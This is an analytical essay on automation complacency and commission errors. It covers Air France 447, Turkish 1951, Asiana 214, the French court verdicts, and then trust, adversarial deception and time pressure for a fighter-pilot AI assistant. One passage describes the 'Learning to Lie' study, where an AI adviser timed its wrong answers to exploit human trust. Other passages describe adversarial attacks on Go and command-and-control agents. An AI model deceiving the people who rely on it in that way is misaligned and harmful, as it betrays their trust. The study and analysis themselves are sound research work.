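Automation complacency is a poor explanation for Air France 447. The autopilot didn't fail silently while nobody was checking it, and the pilot flying took over at once. The crew neglected the nose angle and the height, but by then they were flying by hand, so they were failing to monitor the aircraft rather than its automation. Competing work probably drew attention away from monitoring, as it did in the complacency experiments, since the other co-pilot was reading messages during much of the climb.

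Both pilots noticed the bad speeds within about ten seconds, although no message told them that the readings were unreliable, so their response does not clearly count as an omission error. The computers had detected the disagreement but displayed only its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The pilots failed to start the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which requires them to switch off the flight director and hold a set nose angle and thrust. A clear message might well have prompted them to start it.

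The pilot's response to the flight director is the best candidate for a commission error. The director's bars disappeared and reappeared several times. At 2:10:26 they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing, and from 2:10:42 they indicated 1,400. The system seems to have taken the aircraft's current climb rate as its target when the bars returned, so the bars directed the pilot to continue his mistake. Following them despite a stall warning would be a commission error, and the BEA thinks they probably influenced him. However, he had made most of the first pull while the bars were absent, so they may explain why he kept pulling but not why he began. The recorders didn't store the bars' positions, so the BEA had to recalculate them from incomplete data.

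The stall warning was accurate, but the crew didn't act on it correctly, which is nearly the opposite of a commission error.

The pilot flying may have been confused about two modes. He may still have believed that the computers would prevent a stall, which was no longer true in alternate law. His colleague had read out the change of law, but neither of them may have understood what it meant. The pilot flying may also have thought that the flight director was still guiding him back to the cruising height, as it had before the disconnection. Its bars look the same in either mode and only a label distinguishes them, much as on the panel of the A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. Nobody called out the flight director's new mode. Both confusions are plausible, but the crew's silence is weak evidence of what they believed.

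The disconnection was clearly an automation surprise, and the return of the stall warning probably was too. Automation surprise is therefore the best-supported of these descriptions, but it does not explain why the crew never recovered from the surprise.

### Startle, displays and training

The BEA attributes the violence of the pilot's first pull to startle, the abrupt reaction to a sudden, unexpected event. His worry about the weather ahead may have made it worse. An earlier flight supports this explanation. In November 2003 ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. But they pushed forward hard when the stall warning sounded, and their height varied by less than 600 feet. Startle can therefore explain a few seconds of pulling back, but the BEA accepts that it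 is harder to explain why the Air France pilot continued. It suggests, among other things, that the roll was absorbing his attention, or that he was more or less consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted to make before the autopilot disconnected.

Misleading displays and sounds explain more of what followed. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. A system message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The pilots' theoretical training had linked shaking to flying too fast as well as to stalling, although on an A330 shaking occurs only near a stall. The pilot flying later said he had the impression they "have speed", then cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots who fear going too fast raise the nose and cut the thrust, but if they fear a stall they lower the nose and, at low altitude, add thrust. Over the four minutes the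 pilot flying did some of each, which suggests he was trying to reconcile contradictory signs rather than ignoring a clear one.

The BEA studied 13 earlier flights on which A330s or closely related A340s also lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and the stall warning sounded on nine. None of the crews seems to have carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and pilots often thought the stall warning was wrong. Even so, all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Most pilots kept roughly the normal nose angle or descended. Poor displays made these crews' work harder but didn't usually lead to a crash.

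Both Air France co-pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but in a scenario without the many messages they faced that night. Neither had practised the procedure or manual flying at high altitude. Their stall exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, where there is far more margin before a stall, and they knew the warning was coming. These gaps in training help explain why so many crews didn't use the procedure, but not why only this crew climbed until the aircraft stalled, unless its training was much worse than the others'.

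The most convincing account combines these explanations. Startle probably triggered the climb, poor training left the pilots without a practised response, and the displays did little to help them discover the mistake. One flight is not enough to establish which of these mattered most.

### Had the pilots lost their flying skills?

Pilots who rarely fly by hand may get worse at it, and many people would expect this to explain why a pilot would pull an aircraft into a stall. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. They varied which automation was available and told an accomplice in the other seat to carry out routine tasks but offer no advice.

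The pilots' control skills had mostly survived. During arrivals they missed only one of 48 assigned courses when flying without the autopilot or the flight director, although just two of the 16 said they practised this at least sometimes. They had more trouble controlling speed when they broke off a landing approach. They had the most difficulty navigating without the flight computer. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Seven pilots misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, and six then failed to fly the required heading. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error.

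The researchers then disabled the alerts that normally report instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned height |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| False airspeed on every display | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

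When given false airspeed readings, 15 of the 16 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, so setting it off doesn't suggest an unusually bad pilot. Fourteen lowered the nose when the warning first sounded. Half the pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, but the rest had between 4 and 13.

These results are evidence against a loss of manual flying skills as the main cause of the Air France crash, and fit better with a failure to work out what was happening. But the 747 pilots were flying near an airport, presumably much lower than 35,000 feet, and they knew they were in an experiment. The Air France pilot also had no training in hand-flying an airliner at cruising altitude, so he may never have learned that skill.

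The study gives only indirect evidence that automation weakens pilots' skills, because it had no earlier tests of the same pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft. Its best evidence is that pilots whose minds wandered more during the session triggered more stall warnings, with a correlation of 0.76. With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.91, so some association is likely. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose practice at thinking about the flight. But some people may be more distractible with or without automation. Pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

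### Turkish 1951 and Asiana 214

The A330 alerted its crew when the autopilot disconnected. But in two other accidents, no alarm sounded when the automation stopped maintaining speed, and the crews noticed too late.

On 25 February 2009 Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, was approaching Amsterdam when one of its radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, read −8 feet while the aircraft was nearly 2,000 feet up. The autothrottle closed the throttles, as it would for a landing. The aircraft had joined the approach path from above, so the crew at first expected low power. None of the three pilots in the cockpit reacted to the falling speed until the stall warning went off at about 460 feet. The co-pilot pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled them back. Nine people died in the crash.

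In this accident, a wrong sensor reading put the automation in the wrong mode, and the crew's monitoring then failed. Complacency is a much more plausible explanation here than for Air France 447. The autothrottle normally worked, the crew were busy finishing their landing checks, and no alarm drew attention to the fault until the aircraft was close to a stall. People missed gauge failures under similar conditions in the laboratory. The accident doesn't show how often the pilots had checked their speed on other approaches, so complacency remains an inference.

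Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a sea wall at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 307 people on board died. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected a mode that unexpectedly started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle, which put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed. US investigators found that he thought it still would, which is mode confusion in the strict sense. The evidence for it is better than for Air France 447 because the pilot survived and could explain what he had expected, although he could have misremembered, as the phantom memories in the engine-fire study show.

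All three aircraft ended up too slow with their noses too high, but better training in hand-flying at altitude would have done nothing for the Turkish crew, and a more reliable altimeter would not have helped the Asiana pilot.

### The French courts

French courts have reached opposite verdicts on whether Airbus and Air France are criminally responsible for the crash of flight 447. In April 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies. It found that they had made errors of "imprudence" but saw no indisputable causal link with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

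On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. Its judgment, *Arrêt rendu par la cour d’appel de Paris le 21 mai 2026* (2026), records a fine of €225,000 for each company, the legal maximum. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter over 2009* reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The court rejected the defence argument that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash, and criticised Air France for training that was missing or unsuitable for what the crew faced (Paris Court of Appeal, 2026).

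Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objects that the conviction contradicts both the acquittal and a 2019 decision by the investigating judges to dismiss the case. According to Airways Magazine's *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the Court of Cassation will examine whether the appeal court applied the law correctly, without reopening the facts. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or send the case back for another trial. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

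The appeal court's decision won't settle what the pilot was thinking, because the court had to determine whether the companies were at fault and whether those faults helped cause the deaths. Poor training could have contributed whether the pilot was following the flight director, afraid of flying too fast or too overwhelmed to form any view. The 2023 acquittal also didn't show that the pilots alone were to blame, because a court can find the proof of causation insufficient without deciding what caused the crash.

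The BEA's report on Air France 447 listed the displays, the training and the industry's failure to learn enough from earlier icing incidents, as well as the pilots' actions. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) somewhat exaggerates the difference when it describes a gulf between that report, which it says focused mainly on the pilots, and the court's wider chain of causes. But the BEA's investigations aren't meant to assign blame, so it didn't have to decide whose contribution amounted to a crime.

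### What an accident can prove

A single accident can prove that a sequence of events is possible. Air France 447 showed that a pilot can silence a stall warning by making the stall worse, which a designer might previously have thought too far-fetched. Simulation can sometimes show what would have happened if one thing had been different. When the BEA ran a model of the A330 without the pilot's inputs after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft slowly rolled to the left, but its nose angle and height changed little. The model was valid only until 2:10:54, but that covers most of the climb. The result is strong evidence that the pilot's inputs caused the climb, though it can't show why he made them.

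Accidents are much worse evidence of how often an error occurs or how dangerous it usually is. Investigators study a flight in detail because it ended badly. Suppose they find an unnoticed mode change in six of ten accidents. If six of every ten uneventful flights also had one, the accidents give no evidence that unnoticed mode changes make a crash more likely. To estimate the danger, somebody has to count the flights on which the same error happened without an accident.

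The BEA's 13 earlier flights are only a partial count, and they are not a random sample because the BEA chose events for which it had crew reports. A flight that killed its crew could not have been included. Even in a random sample, no crashes in 13 flights would be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 21%, at the 95% confidence level. The sample is therefore good evidence that crews can survive this failure, but it is a poor basis for estimating how dangerous the failure is.

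Hindsight also distorts how people judge the crew. Anyone reading the BEA's report knows that the aircraft was stalling, so the 54-second warning stands out. The pilots had to pick it out from other alarms, false speeds and changing messages, without knowing which mattered. The BEA tried to correct for this by asking whether a different crew would have responded similarly. Its interviews and incident reports suggest that many crews would have doubted a brief stall warning, and that this part of the crew's behaviour was much less exceptional than it looks afterwards.

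### Handing control back

Automation often disconnects because conditions have become too difficult for it, and the same conditions may also make the pilot's job harder. On Air France 447, the pilots lost the autopilot, the speed readings and the stall protection to a single cause. They then had to fly by hand while working out what had failed, after hours of needing to do neither.

This can happen in any aircraft in which a pilot supervises automation. The pilot is a useful backup only if he or she has enough time to notice the handover, understand the aircraft's state and respond before the situation becomes dangerous. Taking the controls quickly isn't enough, since the Air France pilot did so almost immediately and the aircraft still crashed. Designers should not count a human takeover as a safeguard unless they have tested it with people who didn't know it was coming.

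The time a pilot has to respond depends heavily on the state in which the automation leaves the aircraft. The A330 was close to level, so small corrections would have given the crew time to think. A pilot who gets control back in a steep turn near the ground might have to act before understanding the situation. When a disconnection is predictable, the automation should, where possible, warn the pilot and return the aircraft to a stable path before disconnecting. When it can't, it should at least display why it disconnected. It also shouldn't resume giving guidance until the pilot asks for it. The BEA questioned the automatic return of the A330's flight director for similar reasons.

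Practice should help, but probably not if pilots know exactly what will fail and when. The Have Remy crews had started each run themselves and were waiting for it to end, so their successful takeovers are poor evidence of how a pilot would cope with an unexpected one.

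## Unknown reliability, enemy deception and a pilot alone in the cockpit

Airline pilots have a long record of how their automation performs. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so even a fault that appears once in 100,000 flights soon occurs often enough for manufacturers to find it and instructors to teach it. Nobody has a comparable record for tactical advice, because air forces seldom fight. An assistant that has advised pilots in thousands of practice engagements may never have advised one against a real enemy. A fighter pilot would therefore know much less than an airline captain about when to trust the automation, even with plenty of time and nothing to fear.

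### How much a good record proves

Suppose an assistant gives the right advice with probability *r*, independently each time. The chance that it is right *n* times in a row is *r*ⁿ. In the icing study, the aid had to be right more than about 83% of the time to prevent more stalls than it caused. That threshold doesn't apply to missile shots, but it makes a convenient example. To be 95% confident that an assistant beats it, testers need a run of successes so long that an 83% assistant would manage it less than 5% of the time:

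0.83ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05/ln 0.83 ≈ 16.1

Seventeen trials without a failure are therefore enough. If one trial fails, the testers need 26 in total. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a lower threshold, 70–75%, below which an aid may be worse than no aid. Eleven straight successes would show that an assistant is right more than 75% of the time, and showing that it is right more than 99% of the time takes 299.

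The seventeen trials have to be independent, which makes them harder to collect. Four cues to fire at one enemy formation on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to four, because the same weather, jamming and tactics affect them all. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent that beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Even if those five fights were independent, they would support only a win rate above about 55%, and only against that pilot.

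Simulation can provide as many trials as anyone wants, and a thousand games measure a win rate to within about three percentage points, but only for one opponent and one set of rules. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), programs for a card game were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against a program trained to exploit them. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) trained an agent on a simulated F-16 and then had it fly four other aircraft, where it won 45.5% of its fights on average. That is a respectable result for an agent that had never flown those aircraft, but nobody could have predicted it from the agent's record in the F-16.

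A change in enemy tactics causes the same problem. If the enemy starts firing from longer range or approaching in a new formation, the 17 successes will all have been against the old tactics, and the count for the new ones will start from zero.

### When nobody learns whether the advice was right

A pilot also has to know when the assistant's advice was right. If the assistant recommends a turn to evade a missile and the pilot survives, the missile might have missed anyway. If it advises against shooting at an aircraft that then flies away, the pilot may never learn whose aircraft it was.

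People learn an aid's reliability slowly even when they see every result. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the adviser's next answer would be correct. The adviser's reliability usually changed partway through without warning. The students' estimates followed the change late and incompletely, and the most recent result strongly influenced them.

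The model that fitted best builds on a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. The model keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and uses the fast one when the two differ by enough. The slow learning rate averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the condition. At 0.03, a person needs about 23 outcomes to close half the gap between a wrong estimate and the truth. Some students hardly seemed to learn. When reliability fell from 90% to 70% for 40 ships and then recovered, a model with no learning fitted best for 47% of the students whose results clearly favoured one model.

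The rule needs an outcome to change an estimate, so without one, a pilot would keep whatever estimate came from briefings and training. That estimate might be too low. In one of the experiments, the researchers told students that the adviser had been right 90% of the time, but the students' average starting estimates, according to the model, were between 77% and 84%. Pilots who doubt an unproven assistant have a reason to check it, so on this argument, unknown reliability should make complacency and commission errors less common.

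But doubting an automated aid doesn't reliably lead people to check it. Skitka's students underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) likewise found that military aviators' stated trust in automation was not enough to predict how they used it in a simulator.

Unseen failures may also make an unreliable assistant look consistent, which is one of the conditions for complacency. In the 1993 experiments, a gauge stayed out of range when the automation missed a malfunction, but a pilot may see no sign that the assistant has missed an enemy aircraft.

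Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people an imperfect collision-avoidance aid for drones. False alarms made people less willing to act on the aid's warnings, while missed collisions made them less willing to rely on it when it gave no warning. Both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount, but the researchers had made them equally noticeable. In combat, a false report of an aircraft becomes obvious once somebody gets close enough to see nothing there, whereas a missed aircraft may never be discovered. Pilots would then trust the assistant's reports less but still trust it when it reported nothing. This indirect evidence suggests that pilots would make fewer commission errors after false reports, and at least as many omission errors.

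### Errors that an enemy chooses

Ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France 447 by chance, but an enemy can deliberately target crews who haven't practised for a failure. It can jam a radar, feed it false echoes or fly a decoy to get the assistant to recommend a wasted shot, and it can repeat whatever works.

Average reliability is misleading because it depends on how often each situation comes up, and the enemy has some control over that. Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time in 19 out of 20 equally common situations, and 20% of the time in the other. On average it is right about 94% of the time. If an enemy learns to create the bad situation in a share *w* of engagements, average reliability becomes 0.98 − 0.78*w*. With no change to the software, it falls below 83% once *w* passes about 19%, and to 59% if the enemy manages it half the time. The enemy can also wait to create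 the bad situation until a wrong answer would do the most harm.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. They won more than 97% of their games against it, although human amateurs can beat them. Researchers then tried to defend Go programs by training them against such attacks. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a defended program won every game against the old attacker, but the attacker won 92% of games after training against the new defence.

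Tests with random faults can seriously understate this danger. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested a program that lost some of its legal moves in a small poker game. Removing moves at random lowered its average result from −0.13 to −0.89. When a trained adversary chose which moves to remove, the result fell to −1.89, a drop 2.3 times as large.

In air combat, too, sensor noise differs from deception. In *UAV Autonomous Aerial Combat Maneuver Strategy Generation with Observation Error*, Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2020) criticized earlier learning methods for assuming accurate data and trained a dogfighting agent to tolerate small errors. But they drew the sensor errors at random from a fixed range, which makes them easier to handle than errors an enemy would choose. Training against one kind of interference may not help with another. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning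 for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), false satellite-navigation signals did less harm to an ordinary drone controller than to several that researchers had hardened against other disturbances, although one newer method outperformed them all.

The closest military test used the strategy game StarCraft II, adapted to represent army units. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2024) altered the battlefield data before it reached a trained command agent. They changed each number slightly, in the direction that most disturbed the agent's decision, and this badly misled the agent. Partly trained agents seemed to resist these changes better than fully trained ones, so more training in a simulator without altered data may not help.

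These attackers had advantages that an enemy air force would lack. Dabholkar and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see inside the agent's network, and the Go attackers could practise against KataGo as often as they liked. An enemy pilot may get only a few attempts against an assistant whose workings are secret. But secrecy is not complete protection. The Go attacks also worked on other programs the attackers had never played, and human experts learned to use the strategy themselves.

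An enemy can also deceive an assistant just by flying deceptively. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) presents software that judges an aircraft's intent with 93% accuracy from its type and its position and movement relative to the pilot's own aircraft. One of the software's rules treats an airliner that isn't attacking as non-hostile. The rule is sensible, but a hostile pilot could exploit it by imitating such an airliner. The 93% figure is weak evidence of how well the software would judge pilots who are trying to deceive it.

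People aren't obviously better than software at spotting such tricks. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) reports a war game in which one side attempted nine feints. Software identified four and the human staff three, so both missed more than half, even though no forces were hidden. Nine feints are too few to show which is better.

Whether deception makes pilots check more or less probably depends on how often it happens. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated a person who relies on an AI until its errors become too noticeable. Over ten tasks, two attacks did more harm than a larger number did. Two attacks were most harmful on the first and last tasks, because the gap gave trust time to recover. The simulated person followed rules the researchers wrote, so this is a prediction about people, not evidence of what they do.

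*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested a deceptive AI adviser on 25 teams of three students answering trivia questions. For ten rounds the AI was right 75% of the time, and for the next 15 it chose when to give wrong answers. The students divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answer they believed, and then saw the correct answer. An adviser that used a neural network to predict their trust significantly lowered the teams' scores, while one that used a simpler psychological model had no clear effect. The teams learned to distrust the AI, but only after it had done significant harm.

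An enemy in the air could not time the assistant's errors as precisely, because it would control only some of the assistant's inputs and not its answers. But these students saw the truth after every round. Deception makes the advice people leave unchecked more dangerous, because the errors no longer fall at random and an alert may be least likely to be genuine when it is most persuasive. The evidence doesn't show that deception also makes people check less.

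### Do visible failures keep pilots alert?

There is a good argument that combat protects pilots from complacency. In the 1993 experiments, people caught far more of the automation's failures when its reliability varied than when it was constant. A combat assistant's reliability will surely vary with jamming, terrain and the type of enemy aircraft, so its pilots should also catch more of its failures than they would if its reliability were constant.

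This is plausible for a long campaign or a demanding exercise in which pilots see the assistant fail and talk about it afterwards, but less convincing for the first days of a war. The laboratory automation switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. If an assistant works well through years of peacetime flying and then meets an unfamiliar form of jamming, its reliability has changed only once. Its pilots would face a first failure, which people handle worse than later ones. An enemy who has kept a deception secret also has good reason to use it sparingly.

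Failures don't always make experienced pilots warier, either. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which fighter pilots watched four drones for errors and chose one to make a strike. An unreliable drone among the four did not significantly reduce their trust. The pilots may still have watched the drones closely, since people can check a system they trust. Overall, varying failures should keep pilots alert to the assistant's ordinary faults, which they see often, but protect them much less against enemy deception.

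Air forces could deliberately produce the effect by having instructors make the assistant fail during training and letting pilots find out afterwards. This would also supply some of the missing feedback, though only about failures the instructors had thought of.

### When the display repeats the assistant

The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine could have compared the fire message with other engine instruments. A fighter pilot may have no independent source to check an assistant against. In many modern fighters, software combines reports from the radar, infrared sensors and other aircraft into a single track for each target, a process called sensor fusion. The pilot's display shows these tracks, and if the assistant uses them too, the display will match its advice even when the tracks are wrong. Helsing said that Centaur planned its manoeuvres from the Gripen's own sensors, which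 presumably also feed the pilot's screens.

Suppose an assistant reports that an aircraft is hostile, and the pilot thinks there is a 50% chance that the report is right. If a separate sensor that is right 90% of the time agrees, the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, so the chance is now 90%. If a display that repeats the assistant's data agrees, the chance is still 50%, because the display would agree whether or not the assistant was right. A pilot who treats the display's agreement like the sensor's will wrongly put the chance at 90%.

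A pilot who follows wrong advice with no independent source to check it against has not made a commission error as Skitka defines it. When the pilot and the assistant share data, fewer mistakes therefore count as commission errors, but wrong advice can still lead the pilot to fire at the wrong aircraft.

The airline findings apply when the tracks are right but the assistant reasons badly from them, perhaps by recommending a shot at a target that is out of range. A pilot who checks the display can then catch the mistake. If the tracks themselves are wrong, looking harder at the display won't help and may give the pilot false confidence. Training pilots to cross-check, which reduced commission errors among Skitka's students, would then be useless or harmful.

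Sensor fusion helps because one faulty sensor may stand out against several good ones. But *ARMOR* (2025), which describes a drone controller designed to withstand attacks on its sensors, reports that the controller coped with unfamiliar attacks on one sensor but did much less well when several were attacked together. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019) recommends using varied data sources to test whether a learned model's output is correct. A designer could keep one source, such as the infrared picture, out of the assistant's inputs and show it to the pilot separately. The assistant would lose some accuracy, but the pilot could check its output against a source it had not used. At the least, the display could show which sensors contributed to each track.

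### One seat

The Gripen E and the F-35 carry one pilot, so nobody else in the cockpit can catch that pilot's mistakes. The evidence that a second person catches automation errors is surprisingly weak, although the lack of one is intuitively the most worrying difference from an airliner. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals. In Musaffar and colleagues' experiment, teams of three discussed every answer, and the lying adviser still lowered their scores. If the team's most accurate player was wrong when the adviser lied, it backed that player's answer and so gained a human ally. The teams never learned to give that player's answers more weight. The experiment shows that three people can be too few to stop a lying adviser from lowering scores, but it had no one-person teams, so it doesn't show whether three are safer than one.

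A pilot alone might be more careful, because there is no colleague to leave the checking to. Airline pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. But a pilot alone can still leave the checking to the machine. The students in Skitka's study who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and some of them had worked alone.

The extra work of flying alone is probably a bigger problem than the missing observer. In an airliner, one pilot can fly while the other talks to controllers and reads checklists. A single-seat pilot does all of this and also manages sensors and weapons. Competing work is the best-supported condition for complacency, so a single seat should make complacency worse, though it could either increase or decrease commission errors. An assistant that takes over part of the work might offset the added complacency if the pilot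 uses some of the spare attention to check the assistant.

Most fighters don't fly alone, and a pilot in another aircraft sees the enemy from a different angle. That pilot is a useful check only while the two aircraft's sensor data remain separate. Once a data link has merged the data, both pilots will see the same false track and can confirm it to each other. Wingmen would help more by reporting what their own radar shows before hearing what the assistant has concluded.

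## How time pressure and threat change the use of advice

An airline pilot who doubts a fire message can usually spare a few seconds to look at the engine gauges. A fighter pilot who gets a cue to fire may not have those seconds, and then the airlines' main remedy for commission errors would be useless. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Airlines counter commission errors by having pilots verify advice before they act on it.
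2. Verifying advice takes time.
3. Some combat decisions allow less time than that.
4. For those decisions, somebody has to choose whether to rely on the machine before the engagement begins.

Airlines do depend on verification, but it works less well than the argument requires. Even after being told to verify every instruction, Skitka's students obeyed more than half of the wrong ones. Airlines also make an exception for the most urgent advice. When the collision-avoidance system calls "climb", pilots are trained to start climbing within about five seconds, even if a controller has just told them to descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew obeyed a controller while the other obeyed its collision-avoidance system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Civil aviation has decided in advance that pilots should obey this one kind of machine, because checking its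 advice would use up the time that the warning provides.

### How long a check takes

Few experiments have timed how long people take to check automated advice. In one, rested students ran a simulated life-support system like the one Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used, and had an automated diagnosis to check before ordering a repair. They took 19.6 seconds on average from the alarm to the repair order. The task differs from air combat, but the result suggests that a thorough check can take tens of seconds.

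Now take a beyond-visual-range engagement. Two fighters are 60 km apart and flying straight at each other at 300 metres per second each, so they close at 600 metres per second and meet in 100 seconds. The pilot can't spend all of that on checks. Suppose the pilot wants to fire before the distance falls to 30 km, because an enemy missile becomes too hard to escape after that. If the cue to fire comes at distance *D*, the last good moment to fire is at distance *d*, and the closing speed is *v*, the time available is

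(*D* − *d*)/*v*

For a cue at 60 km, the pilot has 30,000/600, or 50 seconds. If the pilot needs three seconds to take in the cue and two to fire, 45 seconds remain for checking. For a cue at 40 km, about 12 seconds remain. The durations in the table are assumed for a practised pilot, not measured.

| Check | Assumed time | Cue at 60 km (45 s to spare) | Cue at 40 km (12 s to spare) |
|---|---|---|---|
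| Compare the target's range with the missile's | 3 s | fits | fits |
| See whether the target is climbing and where it is heading | 5 s | fits | fits |
| Send a friend-or-foe query and read the reply | 5 s | fits | fits |
| Ask a wingman what their own radar shows | 15 s | fits | too long |
| Ask a battle manager to identify the target | 30 s | fits | too long |

The five checks take 58 seconds when done one after another, so the pilot can't finish them all even at 60 km. Without the call to the battle manager, the other four take 28 seconds and fit easily. At 40 km the pilot has time to check the range and the flight path, but not quite enough to make the friend-or-foe query too.

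When a cue comes late, the pilot can still check the range and flight path on a display, but that display may use the same data as the assistant. There is no time for the more independent checks with a wingman or a battle manager. A hurried pilot may therefore feel that the advice has been verified after checking only the assistant's arithmetic.

Pilots can sometimes gain time. A pilot who turns 90 degrees away from the line between the aircraft halves the closing speed, so the distance takes about 33 seconds instead of 17 to fall from 40 km to 30 km. That is just enough time for every check except the call to the battle manager. But the radar may lose the target, and the pilot has to turn back before firing. Pilots can also do much of the work before the cue arrives. If they identified the target two minutes earlier, they only have to check the range. The premise that time runs out is therefore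 most reliable for targets that appear suddenly, and for advice about a situation that did not exist a few seconds ago.

The argument also leaves out the option of not firing. Suppose the cue is right with probability *q*, a wrong shot costs *F*, and losing a good shot costs *M*, including the danger from an enemy who is still there. Firing at once costs (1 − *q*)*F* on average. If checking reliably exposes a wrong cue, but the delay has a probability *p* of spoiling a good shot, then checking first costs *pqM*. Checking is better when

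*p* < (1 − *q*)*F*/(*qM*)

If the cue is right 90% of the time and a wrong shot is as bad as a lost one, the pilot should check the cue as long as the delay has less than an 11% chance of spoiling the shot. If a wrong shot is ten times as bad, because the target might be an airliner, that threshold rises above 100%. The pilot should then check even if the delay is certain to lose the shot, which amounts to holding fire.

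A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. When there is no time to check a cue, someone has to decide beforehand whether an unchecked cue is good enough for that kind of target, and they may decide that it isn't.

### Wrong advice in a hurried battlefield task

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested how much wrong advice harms decisions made under time pressure. Participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units, with communications in a separate window, then picked the most dangerous enemy and chose a friendly unit to attack it. Their decisions were 89% accurate without an aid and 70% accurate when an aid gave wrong advice.

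*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the four kinds of aid. One listed the possible pairings of units, along with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the participant. The other three recommended pairings by ranking them all, showing the best three, or showing only the best one. When the advice was right, accuracy rose most with the single best pairing, and participants decided significantly faster with the aids that made recommendations. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three of those aids but not with the plain list. An earlier air-defence targeting experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) also found that imperfect advice did more harm when it came as a recommendation.

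This finding supports status displays more strongly than the icing study did, because the pattern held for three forms of recommendation. Offering three options instead of one did not prevent the loss, so adding a second and third option probably does little to keep pilots thinking.

The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time, and wrong advice lowered accuracy more when it came from the more reliable aid, presumably because participants had more reason to expect it to be right. If people are 70% accurate when the advice is wrong, an aid that is right 80% of the time improves on their unaided accuracy of 89% only if they are more than about 94% accurate when the advice is right ((89 − 0.2 × 70)/0.8). At 60% reliability the required accuracy exceeds 100%, so the aid could not help, although this calculation uses the average penalty for wrong advice and the actual penalty at that level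 was smaller. These calculations leave out speed, and in an engagement a slightly less accurate decision that comes in time can be the better one.

Participants would have scored close to zero if they had followed all of the wrong advice, so they were still rejecting most of it. Since everyone was under time pressure, the experiment can't show how much of the loss time pressure caused.

### What happens when people have less time

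Experiments that vary the deadline mostly find that hurried people rely more on automation. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People depended on the aid more when they had less time, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened their results when it wasn't. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) explains the improvement by noting that people with plenty of time tended to overrule a very good aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. In its own experiment, hurrying helped less when the targets were easy to find.

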